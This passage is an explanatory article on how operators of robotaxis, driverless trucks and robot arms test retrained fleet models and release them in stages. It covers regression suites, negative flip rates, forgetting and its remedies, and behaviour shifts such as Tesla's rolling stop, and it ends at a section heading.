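# Staged rollout and regression testing of retrained robot fleet models

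## How one retrained model reaches a whole fleet, and the claim to be tested

Staged rollout means giving a new version of a program to a few machines first, and to the rest only if those few behave well. Regression testing means running a stored set of tests on each new version and comparing the results with those of the previous version. Both practices come from software engineering. Operators of robotaxis, driverless trucks and robot arms apply them to a neural network that they repeatedly retrain on data their robots collect at work. All the robots in a fleet run the same version of the network.

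That network, or set of networks, is the fleet model. Sharing it lets every robot learn from what any one of them encounters. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robot arms pooled their attempts at a task and used one shared model. The success rate for packaging a phone, a job with several stages, rose from 79.2% to 98.3% over 120 trials on two arms that had supplied none of the training data. But sharing also spreads regressions, which are things the new version does worse than the version it replaces. Once an update has reached the whole fleet, no robot is left that does those things as well as before.

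### The life of one version

Otis (2024), director of autonomy at the self-driving truck company Kodiak Robotics, gave an unusually complete account of how a version comes about in the conference talk *Eighty-Thousand Pound Robots*. At the time, the company had 36 vehicles and was driving at a rate of about a million autonomous miles a year.

Most of what a truck records on a highway is routine, so Kodiak runs small programs, called triggers, that mark the moments worth keeping. One trigger fires on a crowd of people at the roadside, and another on input unlike anything in the training data, such as condensation on a camera lens. When a truck cannot find a way to continue, it pulls over and calls for help, and that call is also a trigger. Any engineer can write a new trigger and run it over the company's archive to find past moments it would have marked. Engineers can also describe a scene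 in words, such as a police car on the highway, and a vision-language model (a network that relates images to text) searches for it.

Operators differ in how they select the data that the next version trains on. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model called the Critic that flags poor driving in records from the company's robotaxi fleet. Waymo then generates a better course of action for each flagged event and trains on that. For the 96 arms, people only had to mark each attempt as a success or a failure and put the scene back in order. The training program took up to three seconds of recording from near the end of each failure, searched the stored successes for similar moments, and gave those moments extra weight in training. It never imitated a failed attempt, and it dropped older successes as new ones came in.

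Retraining then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that hold what the network has learned. Waymo first trains a large "teacher" network that is too big to run on a car, then distils it by training a smaller "student" network, which drives the car, to reproduce what the teacher does.

New weights need the software around them to work, so the operator considers the two for release together, as a release candidate. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists what a release candidate should contain, using an imagined fleet of robots that open and handle vials. The release manifest names the weights, the processing of camera images before they reach the model, the units and scaling of the model's actions, the controller code and its settings, the motor firmware, and the hardware revisions that the release supports. It also links each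 robot to its own calibration. These details matter because new weights combined with an old action convention, for example, can turn a good correction into an unintended movement. *ZEST* (2026) describes similar records for legged robots. Its pipeline saves each policy in a registry along with its configuration, which sets up the simulator automatically, and the same automated process later loads the policy onto the physical robot.

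Engineers next test the retrained model for a specific operational design domain (ODD), the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an operator lets a robot work by itself. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a procedure in which Waymo's engineers assemble concrete scenarios for a given ODD, run the candidate software through all of them in simulation, and compare the resulting collisions and serious injuries with criteria set in advance. Waymo (2020) also described a 113-acre closed course on a former air force base in California, where staff stage encounters with cyclists and bad weather and evaluate new software before the fleet gets it.

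Kodiak has a new candidate version ready at 1 a.m. every Friday and tests it for seven days against the current version, which the company calls stable. By the following Friday, the candidate has driven roughly 5,000 to 10,000 miles on the road and about a million in simulation, and the autonomy team reviews the figures together and decides whether to promote it. Promotion alone doesn't allow a version to drive without a safety driver. For that, the team puts a stable version through a much longer test plan three or four times a year, and a safety review board must approve it. Waymo reviews safety-relevant updates using the twelve acceptance criteria announced in its *Safe to Deploy* (2025).

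An operator can deliver a retrained model to its fleet through an over-the-air (OTA) update. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021), the United Nations rule on vehicle software updates, defines this as "any method of making data transfers wirelessly instead of using a cable". In practice the term covers software or model weights that an operator sends to its robots over a network, with no workshop visit. A robot may not need the network to run the model once it is installed. Kodiak's models run on the truck, which keeps driving without a connection.

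Delivery can be very quick. Otis says his team's rule is that a new engineer should be able to ship code to any truck in the country within 24 hours of joining. In *SOP* (2026), a research system for robots that learn while they work, the robots usually fetch new weights within seconds to tens of seconds, and they switch to them between attempts so that the model does not change mid-task. So if a new version takes weeks to reach a whole fleet, the operator has chosen that pace. Some research systems do not wait at all. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026), which presents a system that verifies each candidate before adopting it, notes that comparable methods typically deploy every updated policy.

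Once the new version is deployed, it encounters new situations, the triggers fire again, and the fleet learning cycle restarts as new training data accumulates.

### Why new weights differ from a changed line of code

Suppose an engineer edits the line of ordinary code that sets how far a truck stays behind the vehicle ahead, raising the gap from three seconds to four. A colleague can read the changed line, and software tools can find every other part of the program that uses the number. Code can still fail in surprising ways. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes how the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because old experimental code started running again. But someone who wants to know what the edit could affect has a place to start looking.

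Retraining adjusts many weights together, and the same weights are used in many situations, so extra practice with road cones may alter how the model treats bicycles. Sculley and colleagues, writing about Google's machine-learning systems in general, called this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They applied it to input signals, learning settings, sampling methods and data selection. In a fleet, the data selection changes in every retraining cycle, because that is the purpose of the cycle.

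They make two other points that apply well to robots. First, compilers and linkers trace which pieces of code depend on which, but equivalent tools for tracing dependence on data are far less common. Second, a live system that keeps updating often influences its own later behaviour, for instance by affecting which data it will train on, and this makes it hard to predict what a model will do before its release. The arms that learned from their own successes are a direct example of a model shaping its own training data.

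Retraining can damage a model by causing forgetting, in which training on new data removes a skill the old model had. It can also cause a behaviour shift, in which a change in the data alters how the model habitually acts, whether or not any test fails.

The law on vehicle updates relies on makers being able to identify what each update affects. UNECE requires makers of road and farm vehicles to document each update's purpose and the systems or functions it may affect, and to confirm that the update has passed verification and validation. Makers must also tell the vehicle's user about any changes to its functions. The affected functions are easy to list for a patch to the windscreen wipers, but a retrained driving model could affect any part of driving, so the list would not help a tester decide what to test.

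Engineers can design a system to limit how far an unexpected change in behaviour spreads and how much harm it does. Kodiak divides its system into several neural paths that read the sensors independently, so that the team can retrain one and keep the rest. Otis says changes would become prohibitively expensive if each one meant validating the whole system again. Kodiak also surrounds the learned parts with a safety monitor, whose guarantees it checks on every release. Waymo likewise has a separate layer on the car that verifies the trajectories its model proposes. Sculley and colleagues also suggest isolating models from one another, but warn that when a system combines the outputs of several models, improving one can make the whole less accurate if the remaining errors are more alike than before. These designs do not show which behaviours changed in the retrained part. Finding that out requires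 watching the model in a test or at work.

### The claim and its five premises

Operators test retrained models and release them in stages. It seems reasonable to claim that together these steps catch a bad version before every robot has it. *Physical AI* describes how such a release should go for a hypothetical fleet of robots that handle vials. The new model first goes through interface checks, replays of recorded data, simulation, and runs on real control hardware connected to a simulated world. A small subset of the fleet then tries it under supervision while the other robots stay on the previous release for comparison. If caps start to slip more often, operators stop the rollout and return the affected robots to the earlier configuration.

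*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a similar division of work. Waymo's Risk Management Program is meant to find and resolve potential safety issues before new software drives on public roads, and its Field Safety Program deals with issues discovered after release.

Each route rests on premises of its own. Otis mentions cyclists crossing an interstate highway as a case where a new version might do worse, and it serves well as an example. Suppose the old version braked for them in good time and the new one brakes late. The pre-release route catches this if two things are true:

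- Premise 1: the regression suite, the stored set of tests that every candidate must take, contains a test of the skill that was lost. Here that means a scenario with a cyclist crossing a highway.
- Premise 2: the test is faithful enough to fail. The simulated cyclist, or the dummy on the closed course, has to provoke the same late braking that a real one would.

The field route needs three:

- Premise 3: the first robots to get the new version, the canary group, meet the situation often enough. How often a group of robots meets a given situation in a given time is its exposure.
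- Premise 4: someone recognises the failure and ties it to the new version, and does not put it down to an odd cyclist or a worn brake.
- Premise 5: the operator stops the rollout and restores safe behaviour in time, for example by a rollback, which returns the robots to an earlier version.

The claim holds for a given regression if premises 1 and 2 are both true, or if premises 3, 4 and 5 are all true. It has to be judged separately for each regression, because the same procedure could catch within an hour a truck that drifts out of its lane, yet miss the late braking for months.

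The claim is attractive because either regression tests or a staged rollout can catch a regression, but its value depends on whether both miss the same ones. If each misses one regression in ten and their failures are independent, both will miss the same regression about once in a hundred. If they always miss the same regressions, the combined miss rate stays at one in ten and the second check adds nothing. Their failures could overlap, for example, when a situation is so rare that nobody thought to write a test for it, because a handful of trucks will also seldom meet it.

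The pre-release route also assumes that a failed test blocks the candidate. At Kodiak, many of the automated checks must pass, but a person makes the final decision on whether a release is good enough, and that person could approve a version that did worse on cyclists because it did better elsewhere.

A regression caught in simulation has hurt nobody, but in the field the late braking has to happen at least once in front of a real cyclist before anyone can notice it, possibly without a safety driver in the cab. This is compatible with the claim, which is only that the fault stays within the early stages of a phased rollout, in which the operator releases a version in growing steps and decides after each step whether to continue. "In time" in premise 5 therefore means at least "before the last step", though it would need a stricter meaning to protect the people near the first few trucks.

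## What retraining can break: lost skills and shifted behaviour

A model has regressed if it handles a situation worse than the previous version did. Braking later for cyclists on the highway would be a regression whatever the cause, but it would count as forgetting only if training on new data had removed the skill. A behaviour shift is harder to see because it can leave every test result unchanged. For example, a truck that used to follow the vehicle ahead at three seconds and now follows at two may still finish every test drive without a collision.

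### Failures that only look like forgetting

A fault in the code or settings around a model can look like a lost skill. Suppose a robot arm receives sound new weights, but the software still scales the model's outputs in the old way. The gripper would stop short of the cup every time, as if the robot had forgotten how to grasp. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a similar mismatch. They trained one model on a series of robot-arm tasks, scaling the recorded movements of each task by that task's own range, and then used the first task's range in all the tests. The model did best when they used one fixed scaling for both training and testing. Unlike a forgotten skill, a scaling fault can be fixed by correcting a setting, without changing the weights.

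A model can also start to fail without being changed, because the world around it changes. If a city repaints its bus lanes and the robotaxis start to hesitate at them, last month's version would hesitate too. Engineers can check this by running the old version on the new recordings, if they still have it. Other failures are old but newly noticed. If no Waymo version had ever handled stopped school buses properly, for example, the failures that led to the company's 2025 recall would be a long-standing gap rather than a regression.

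Retraining can also break skills by chance. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of an image classifier trained on the same pictures from different random starting weights. Both got 78.3% of the test pictures right, but they disagreed on 10.4% of them. If half of those disagreements went each way, replacing one copy with the other would introduce errors on about 5% of the pictures, even with no new data. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) found a similar effect in language classifiers, where changing only the random seed broke between 2.3% and 4.2% of the cases on four tasks. A broken test after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the new data did the damage. An operator first needs to know how many tests would break if it trained twice on the old data.

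### Counting what broke

Yan and colleagues gave the name negative flip to a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Their measure is a simple fraction:

negative flip rate = (cases the old version passes and the new version fails) ÷ (all cases)

Xie and colleagues use the same formula. Other researchers divide only by the cases that the old version passed, which gives the share of working behaviour that has stopped working. The fewer cases the old version passed, the more the two figures differ. In *ContinualDrive*, a benchmark for retrained driving planners, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) retrained a planner that had passed 32 of 56 simulated scenarios, and it then failed 19 of those 32. That is 34% of all the scenarios but 59% of those the old version passed, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without its denominator.

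On a regression suite of 1,000 scenarios, the old version might pass 950 and the new one 960, because retraining fixed 40 failures and caused 30 new ones.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passed | 920 | 30 |
| Old version failed | 40 | 10 |

The new version passes more scenarios overall, but three quarters of its 40 failures are on scenarios that the old version passed. Its negative flip rate is therefore 30 in 1,000, or 3% (3.2% of the 950 scenarios that the old version passed). Yan and colleagues also compare negative flips with the number expected from unrelated models. Two models with these pass rates and independent failures would have a negative flip rate of 0.95 × 0.04 = 3.8%, so this update causes only about a fifth fewer negative flips than switching to an unrelated model would.

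Suppose 12 of the 1,000 scenarios test one rare skill, such as braking for cyclists who cross a highway, and the old version passed all 12. If the 30 flips were spread at random among the 950 earlier passes, about 0.4 of them would fall in this group on average. If all 12 are among the 30, the new version has lost the skill, but the total and the flip rate are the same as with 30 scattered failures. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the two versions test by test, with the tests grouped by skill.

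Over 12 retraining runs of one planner, Li and colleagues compared its results on each group of scenarios just after it learned that group with its results at the end. It had lost 116 passes and gained 117, so an average over those runs would show almost no change.

### How a network loses a skill

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the error on those examples fastest. It then moves all the weights a little in the opposite direction. This reduces the error on the batch, but the calculation doesn't check how the change affects other examples.

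A little algebra shows why the share of rare examples matters. Let *r* be the gradient for the rare skill, *c* the gradient for everything else, and *p* the rare skill's share of the training mix. One step of size η moves the weights by −η(*p r* + (1 − *p*) *c*), and the error on the rare skill changes by approximately

−η [ *p* |*r*|² + (1 − *p*) *r·c* ]

The first term, from the rare examples, always lowers the error. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the second term lowers it too, so ordinary driving data also improves the rare skill. If they conflict, *r·c* is negative and each step on ordinary data does some harm, which the rare examples have to offset. If the conflict is mild (a cosine of −0.1 between the two directions) and the gradients are equally long, the rare examples must make up about 9% of the mix to hold the skill where it is. At a share of 1%, the skill gets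 worse until its own gradient is about ten times as long as the ordinary one, which usually means that the model has become noticeably bad at it. At a share of zero, nothing offsets the harm. Real training programs use more elaborate steps, but the balance is the same.

A rare case's share of the training data can fall even if no one deletes anything. If an archive of a million driving clips includes 200 that show cyclists crossing a highway, one of the 200 appears about every 39 steps in batches of 128 clips. After the fleet adds a million clips of ordinary driving, one appears about every 78 steps. If the length of the training run is fixed, the new version trains on the cyclist clips half as often as the old one did. Some systems also discard data, as the 96 arms did with their older successes.

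Zhu and colleagues describe a conflict between old and new examples. When their model alternated between training on one-arm and two-arm tasks, it lost two-arm skills during the one-arm training. They attribute this to the one-arm recordings, in which one arm stands idle, so each training step teaches the network to suppress that arm's movements, which the two-arm skills need.

### What experiments have measured

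The most direct evidence for robots comes from that study. Zhu and colleagues began with π0.5, Physical Intelligence's general-purpose vision-language-action model, which has about 2.7 billion weights and turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They recorded 500 demonstrations for each of five one-arm tasks and 300 for each of five two-arm tasks, and trained the model further on one task after another. They then tested all five tasks on the real arms, giving partial credit for each completed stage. On the one-arm tasks, the model trained on all five in sequence averaged 31.4 points out of 100, against 86.9 for models each trained on a single task. It scored 85 on pushing a box, which it had learned last, but 20 on stacking bowls and 0 on hanging up a cup. On the two-arm tasks the average was 38.3, against 88.0 for the single-task models.

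*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that two other pretrained models, tested on simulated tasks, resisted forgetting only when the training mix still contained some old examples. Without them, the success rate on earlier tasks fell by 56 to 76 percentage points on average. One of the models, Pi0, regained its best performance on a lost task in 6% to 10% of the original training steps, whereas a small network without pretraining needed between a third of the original steps and nearly twice as many. Much of the lost skill was evidently still in the weights. An operator who notices the loss can therefore restore the skill with little retraining, but until then the robot will perform worse at that task.

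These experiments are extreme because the training for the fifth task includes no data from the first. An operator with an archive can retrain on old and new data together, which helps a good deal but does not guarantee that every skill survives. Zhu and colleagues also trained a model on all five one-arm tasks at once, weighted equally. It averaged 82.6, compared with 86.9 for the single-task models, but scored only 33.3 on pressing a button, where the single-task model scored 100. They attribute this to skills competing for the same weights, though some of the drop may be chance because they used only one random seed.

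Li and colleagues come closest to the situation of an operator with a version in service. They studied planners, the part of a driving system that turns the positions of surrounding road users into a path for the car. To mimic seven successive updates, they fine-tuned two planners on seven groups of scenarios, one group at a time, using real driving logs from the public nuPlan collection. They then tested the results in closed-loop simulation, where the planner's actions change what happens next, and compared them with the original planners. In the 24 runs of their main suite, no final version was measurably better than the original. In the worst case, Diffusion Planner passed 48 of 56 scenarios before the updates, but after the main run of one training scheme it failed 28 of those 48 and passed 2 that it had failed before.

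Most of that damage came from a single update. Training on the group labelled "stationary" raised the planner's average distance from the human driver's path by about eight metres on the other six groups. When Li and colleagues moved this group to the start and then to the middle of the sequence, the damage moved with it. The next update largely undid the damage, so an operator who released after the stationary update would have shipped a much worse planner than one who waited for the next update. The study rearranged existing logs and did not involve a fleet. Li and colleagues also suspect that a common stabilising technique, which keeps a running average of the weights, might have prevented the collapse, but they did not test it.

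Research on forgetting usually compares a model at the end of training with the same model just after it learned each task. By that measure the other planner, PlanTF, showed no detectable forgetting, with an average change of −0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it was 0.135 worse than the version in service, because most of the loss happened during the learning itself, before the usual baseline is taken. A retrained fleet model should therefore be compared with the version now on the robots.

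Retraining can also make a model miss objects it used to recognise. Several recent driving systems are built by fine-tuning a general vision-language model, trained on varied images, on driving data. In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026), Mao, Wang and colleagues chose 1,000 road scenes with unusual features, such as geese or a police officer, and asked models to list the objects that mattered. Fine-tuned driving models kept between 30% and 74% of the recall of the general models they were built from, and those trained on many sources of data kept more than those trained on one. One driving model overlooked kerbs and rocks that the general model it was built from had recognised. The models gave written answers, which another language model marked, so the figures do not directly measure how well the models drive.

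*TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that training on robot data alone took a vision-language model from 88.87% to 0.04% on POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture. A score that close to zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, so it is weak evidence about what the network could still see. A robot also doesn't need to answer such questions. But mixing in ordinary picture questions at a one-to-one ratio did not prevent the loss either, so a rule of thumb for mixing data may not protect old abilities.

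### Training the next version to keep old successes

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes stored old examples into the new training. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, replay raised the final average from 31.4 to 97.2 on the one-arm tasks and from 38.3 to 97.2 on the two-arm tasks. The store held a fifth of the demonstrations, though a fiftieth did almost as well. The share of training batches drawn from the store mattered more than its size. When 5% of batches came from old data, earlier tasks still lost 21 points on average, and at 20% they lost nothing. At 50% the earlier tasks improved, but the model learned new ones less well. Replay took 24,000 training steps in total, compared with 20,000 for plain sequential training.

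Replay also worked for the driving planner that had lost 28 scenarios. With replay, it lost 1 and gained 2 on a panel of 56. On a larger panel of 630 scenarios, however, the same planner scored slightly below the version in service (0.820 against 0.851), so the clean result on the smaller panel was partly due to testing too few scenarios.

Replay protects only what is in the store. Li and colleagues kept one group of scenarios, high-speed driving, out of both the updates and the store, and used it only for testing. The planner's error there rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres, even though it had forgotten almost nothing on the groups it was replaying. More than half of the rise appeared after the first update, when the researchers had also stopped using averaged weights, so replay does not explain all of it. Still, replay will not preserve a model's handling of cyclists if nobody stored examples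 of them. Choosing the proportion of replayed data is also laborious. *Actions as Language* (2025) notes that finding a good mixture of robot data and general data takes many training runs and evaluations on real robots.

Instead of revisiting old data, engineers can restrict how far the weights move. Elastic weight consolidation does this by estimating which weights mattered most for earlier tasks and penalising changes to them. It hardly reduced forgetting in the simulated arm tasks described above, but *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that it improved results on a driving benchmark, though it required a lot of computation. The paper also presents its own refinement method, which led the model to forget 41% fewer cases than tuning the entire model by reinforcement learning (training by reward).

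Other designs freeze most of the network. *LiloDriver* (2025) describes a planner that keeps the part that reads the scene fixed and adds rare cases to a separate memory. Its results on common scenarios stayed stable as four rare types were added. Mao and colleagues froze a vision-language model and trained small add-on modules that are used in particular kinds of scene. This retained 79% of the recall of rare objects, compared with 64% when they retrained everything. Freezing most of the weights doesn't always prevent losses, though. Li and colleagues trained only small add-on modules, 0.6% of the weights, in the driving planner that lost 28 scenarios. The same planner lost 14 when they retrained every weight.

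Positive-congruent training, developed by Yan and colleagues, is designed to reduce flips directly. The new model learns from the correct answers, while a second term in the training objective penalises it for departing from the old model's outputs, with extra weight on the examples the old model got right. This leaves the new model free to differ mainly where the old one was wrong. In their test on a large image collection, the flip rate fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate rose from 30.29% to 30.47%. Simply giving those examples more weight in ordinary training reduced flips far less, and on a second image collection it increased them. When Xie and colleagues applied a version of the method to language classifiers, the average flip rate fell by about a third.

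Both teams also tried ensembles, which combine the answers of several separately trained models. Since the quirks of individual training runs partly cancel out, two ensembles disagree less than two single models do. Yan and colleagues reached a flip rate of 1.70% this way, with about 16 times as many parameters to run. A car or a robot arm that has to react within a fraction of a second can rarely run that many in time.

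*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) describes a kind of regression that positive-congruent training can miss. A new model can give the right answer on the original picture but fail on a slightly altered copy that the old model handled correctly. The alterations in the paper were deliberate attacks, but the same problem probably affects tests on recorded scenarios. A new version might pass a recorded scenario with a cyclist and fail if the cyclist rides half a metre further left.

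The cheapest method works on weights that already exist. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, fine-tune the old model on the old and new data together and then blend the two sets of weights:

final weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × new weights

With α at 0 the result is the new model, and with α at 1 it is the old one. In all but one of the experiments, a value in between kept the new model's accuracy and reduced the flips by up to a factor of three. The blended model takes no more compute to run than either original. The experiments used text classifiers with at most 1,500 training examples, a very different task from driving a truck. The blend is also a new, untested model, so the operator has to run it through the test suite like any other candidate.

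Schumann and colleagues assumed access to all the old data and used all of it, so this was not forgetting in the classic sense, but plain retraining still produced enough flips to need a remedy. None of the methods that they or the others tested eliminated the flips.

### When the habit changes and the tests still pass

Everything so far has relied on tests with a right answer. Positive-congruent training, for example, preserves the old model's behaviour where that model was right, so the right answers must be known first. But many driving habits have no agreed right answer, or have one that people routinely ignore.

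*Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* reports a shift in behaviour after driving models were refined by reinforcement learning. One of the fully tuned models had a non-collision score of 0.99, the best in the comparison, but the fully tuned models made poor progress along their routes, and the paper describes them as overly conservative. A test suite that checked only for collisions would have approved such a model and missed its excessive caution.

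In October 2020 Tesla began giving selected owners a test version of its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving. Tesla had deliberately included a "rolling stop" function, which let the car pass an all-way stop sign at up to 5.6 miles per hour without halting. The function worked only if the car detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and the roads had speed limits of 30 miles per hour or less. After meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, Tesla recalled the software in early 2022 and switched the function off with an over-the-air update to nearly 54,000 cars. Tesla stated in its recall report that it knew of no crashes or injuries from the function.

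The cars did what Tesla designed them to do, so any test written from the design would have passed. But traffic law requires a full stop, and about fifteen months after the function first reached customers, the regulator judged that driving through without one could raise the risk of a crash.

A driving model can learn to roll through stop signs without anyone designing it to. Human drivers often do this, so a model that learns by imitating them will tend to do the same unless engineers select the recordings carefully. Tesla moved towards this kind of system with version 12 of its software, which reached customers in 2024 and replaced much of the hand-written driving code with a network trained on video of human drivers. If such a network learned to make rolling stops, there would be no line of code to disable. The operator would have to add a rule outside the network that enforces the stop,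 or retrain the network, which could break something else.

Late in 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Waymo's cars had begun to drive more like impatient city drivers. A Waymo manager told the paper that the company wanted them to be "confidently assertive", which suggests that at least part of the change was intended. The public reports do not establish whether it came from new training data, an adjusted setting or a written rule, so it may not be a behaviour shift in the strict sense. Police in San Bruno, California, had stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn that September, but this could equally have been an isolated mistake.

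There is a reasonable argument for making cars more assertive, since a car that waits for a larger gap than any human would holds up traffic and encourages drivers behind it to overtake badly. But people nearby have adapted to the old behaviour, and a pedestrian who has learned that these cars always yield may step out in front of one that no longer does. Both effects are real, and test cases cannot determine how to weigh them.

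A change in behaviour is clearly a fault when it breaks the law, as the rolling stop did, even if the designers wanted it. A legal change is a fault only by some chosen standard, which the operator usually sets. The UN duty to tell users about changed functions would hardly apply to a truck that follows half a second closer, since its functions are the same. Outsiders mostly learn of such a change by encountering it on the road.

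To detect shifted behaviour, an operator has to count passed tests and also measure driving habits, such as how often the vehicles stop fully at stop signs or how much space they leave around a cyclist. It also has to choose what to compare these figures with, because small changes between versions can add up. For example, a release rule might allow the average following gap to shrink by up to 5% from one version to the next. If the gap starts at three seconds and six releases in a row each cut it by 0.1 seconds, every release passes because no cut is larger than 4%. The vehicles then follow at 2.4 seconds, a fifth closer than before, although nobody decided that they should.

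## Regression suites: what they contain and how two versions are compared

Premise 1, that the regression suite contains a test of the lost skill, depends on where the scenarios come from. Even with the right scenario in the suite, a bad version can still pass if the operator compares only the total scores.

### Where the scenarios come from

According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, the company's engineers cut some virtual tests from recordings of public-road driving, stage and record others on a closed course, and build the rest from scratch in the simulator. Road recordings contain real sensor noise and real human behaviour, but cover only situations the fleet has already met. On a closed course, staff can produce rare events on demand, using mannequins in place of people when an event is too dangerous. For collision-avoidance tests, engineers alter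 the staged recordings, changing the positions or speeds of other road users so that a manoeuvre the test drivers performed safely becomes an emergency. Scenarios built from scratch cover what staff can't stage, such as high-speed conflicts or encounters with light rail, but they depend on realistic simulated sensor data.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* describes a procedure for deciding which scenarios to stage or invent. Waymo's engineers wrote a scenario description language with terms for the kinds of road user, where each one starts and ends, the signs and signals, the road layout and the manoeuvre. They combine these terms systematically and remove combinations that lie outside the ODD or can't lead to a conflict, such as two cars from opposite directions that both turn right. They then consider factors that could make a scenario harder, including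 a blocked view, a steep slope or a low sun. Finally, they check the list against US crash databases and video from studies of ordinary drivers to find any known types of crash it lacks.

Waymo used this procedure when it expanded its driverless service from the suburbs around Chandler, Arizona, to San Francisco and central Phoenix. It started with the Chandler scenarios, dropped those that no longer applied, such as roundabouts, and measured what its test vehicles met more often in the new areas. Crowds of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times more likely in San Francisco than in Chandler. Scooter and skateboard riders who were close and fast turned up 17 times as often in the two city areas. The engineers therefore staged scenarios in which a pedestrian broke out of a crowd, a scooter rider swerved out of a crosswalk into the car's path, and a person jumped from the back of a double-parked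 truck. The final set had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of which involved a pedestrian or a cyclist.

Road testing then revealed gaps in the list. Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions that followed a safety driver's decision to take over, all of them cases where the car was responding to someone else's action. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of these, or 25%, so the company added new ones. In 46 of the 106, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way that nobody had listed. Waymo's systematic search had missed these conflicts even though they were common enough to occur during test driving, so its coverage of rarer ones may well be worse.

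A single recording of a failure is a weak test because a retrained model may learn to handle that recording and little else. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes a method for turning one failure into a family of tests. The method extracts the pattern that caused the failure, generates controlled variations of the scenario, and uses evidence from each run to check whether the cause is the same. For example, if a car hits a cyclist because it lost track of him behind a parked van, a variation in which it hits him because its brakes responded slowly doesn't belong in the family. After an update, engineers can rerun the family to see whether the original fault persists, has weakened or is gone.

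Some suites contain tests that the current version is expected to fail. *Progression, Regression, and Modular Testing* (2020), by Applied Intuition, which sells simulation software, distinguishes these "progression" suites from regression suites. A progression suite collects situations that the team wants a future version to handle, such as aggressive cut-ins on highways, and engineers run it nightly to track progress. Unlike a failure in the regression suite, a failure in the progression suite doesn't block a change to the code.

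### When a single scenario counts as passed

Applied Intuition recommends taking pass criteria directly from the system's requirements and making them as specific as possible. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues, 2026), a study of tests for over-the-air updates, used two such criteria. A simulated car had to stay at least 20 metres behind the vehicle ahead throughout the run and within one metre of the centre of its path.

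Waymo's collision-avoidance tests measure whether the car makes contact with another road user, excluding impacts to the car's rear or while it is stationary, and whether that contact counts as a serious injury event. Waymo decides this by estimating the risk of serious injury from the speed and angle of impact. The threshold is a 10% risk for an adult pedestrian or a cyclist, 5% for a collision between vehicles and 1.5% for a child on foot.

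A pass or fail result discards useful information. If the old version stopped eight metres short of the cyclist and the new one stops one metre short, both pass. Bombarda and colleagues instead recorded a margin for each run, which is the closest the run came to breaking a requirement. Comparing margins would show both the lost seven metres and gradual changes in following distance that pass every test.

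A pass rule also locks in the behaviour its writer wanted at the time. One of the updates simulated by Bombarda and colleagues cut the cruise control's following distance from 20 metres to 10 and reduced how hard the car could brake. It failed 23 of the 133 cruise-control tests, all of which the earlier software had passed. The shorter distance was a design choice, so somebody would have to decide whether to change the update or the rule.

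### The pass rule for a group

No driver can avoid every collision, so a suite of emergencies needs a standard other than a perfect score. Waymo scores its car against a simulated human driver who is sober and always watching the conflict, which no real driver does all the time. The simulated driver's reaction time comes from a model fitted to recordings of human drivers. The simulation tries braking alone and swerving to each side, then keeps the best result. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, this reference driver removed 84% of the serious injury risk when it was responding to another road user's mistake. Waymo makes scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists harder for the car to pass by giving the reference driver faster reactions in them than in scenarios with vehicles.

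The scenarios are sorted into 35 groups by the type of conflict and the other road user, and again into two broad groups, one for vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists. The car must do at least as well as the reference driver on both collisions and serious injury events in every group, so a good result with turning cars can't make up for a bad one with pedestrians.

This rule compares the car with a human standard, though, so a new version can be worse than the old one and still pass. With over 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, each group has about 370 on average. Suppose one group of 370 includes 12 scenarios with a cyclist crossing a highway. The reference driver collides in 40 of the 370, and the old version collides in 20, none of them cyclist scenarios. A new version that collides in all 12 cyclist scenarios and matches the old one elsewhere has 32 collisions. That is still fewer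 than the reference driver's 40, so the new version passes even though it can no longer avoid the cyclist in any of the 12 scenarios.

Waymo also compares each candidate with the previous release, and *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* gives a rare public account of such a comparison. In one group of scenarios, where pedestrians cross in front of the car, the candidate did worse than the previous release but still met the acceptance criteria. Engineers found that the old release had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, whereas the candidate braked earlier and harder, which led to more simulated collisions in total. The change also altered when the reference driver began evasive manoeuvres, and measured against that driver there was only one more collision. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and did no further testing.

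The comparison revealed a change that the acceptance criteria had missed. People then judged the change and accepted a version with more simulated collisions because they preferred the way it drove. They may have been right, but outsiders can't check because Waymo treats its specific scenarios and metrics as proprietary.

### What a total can hide

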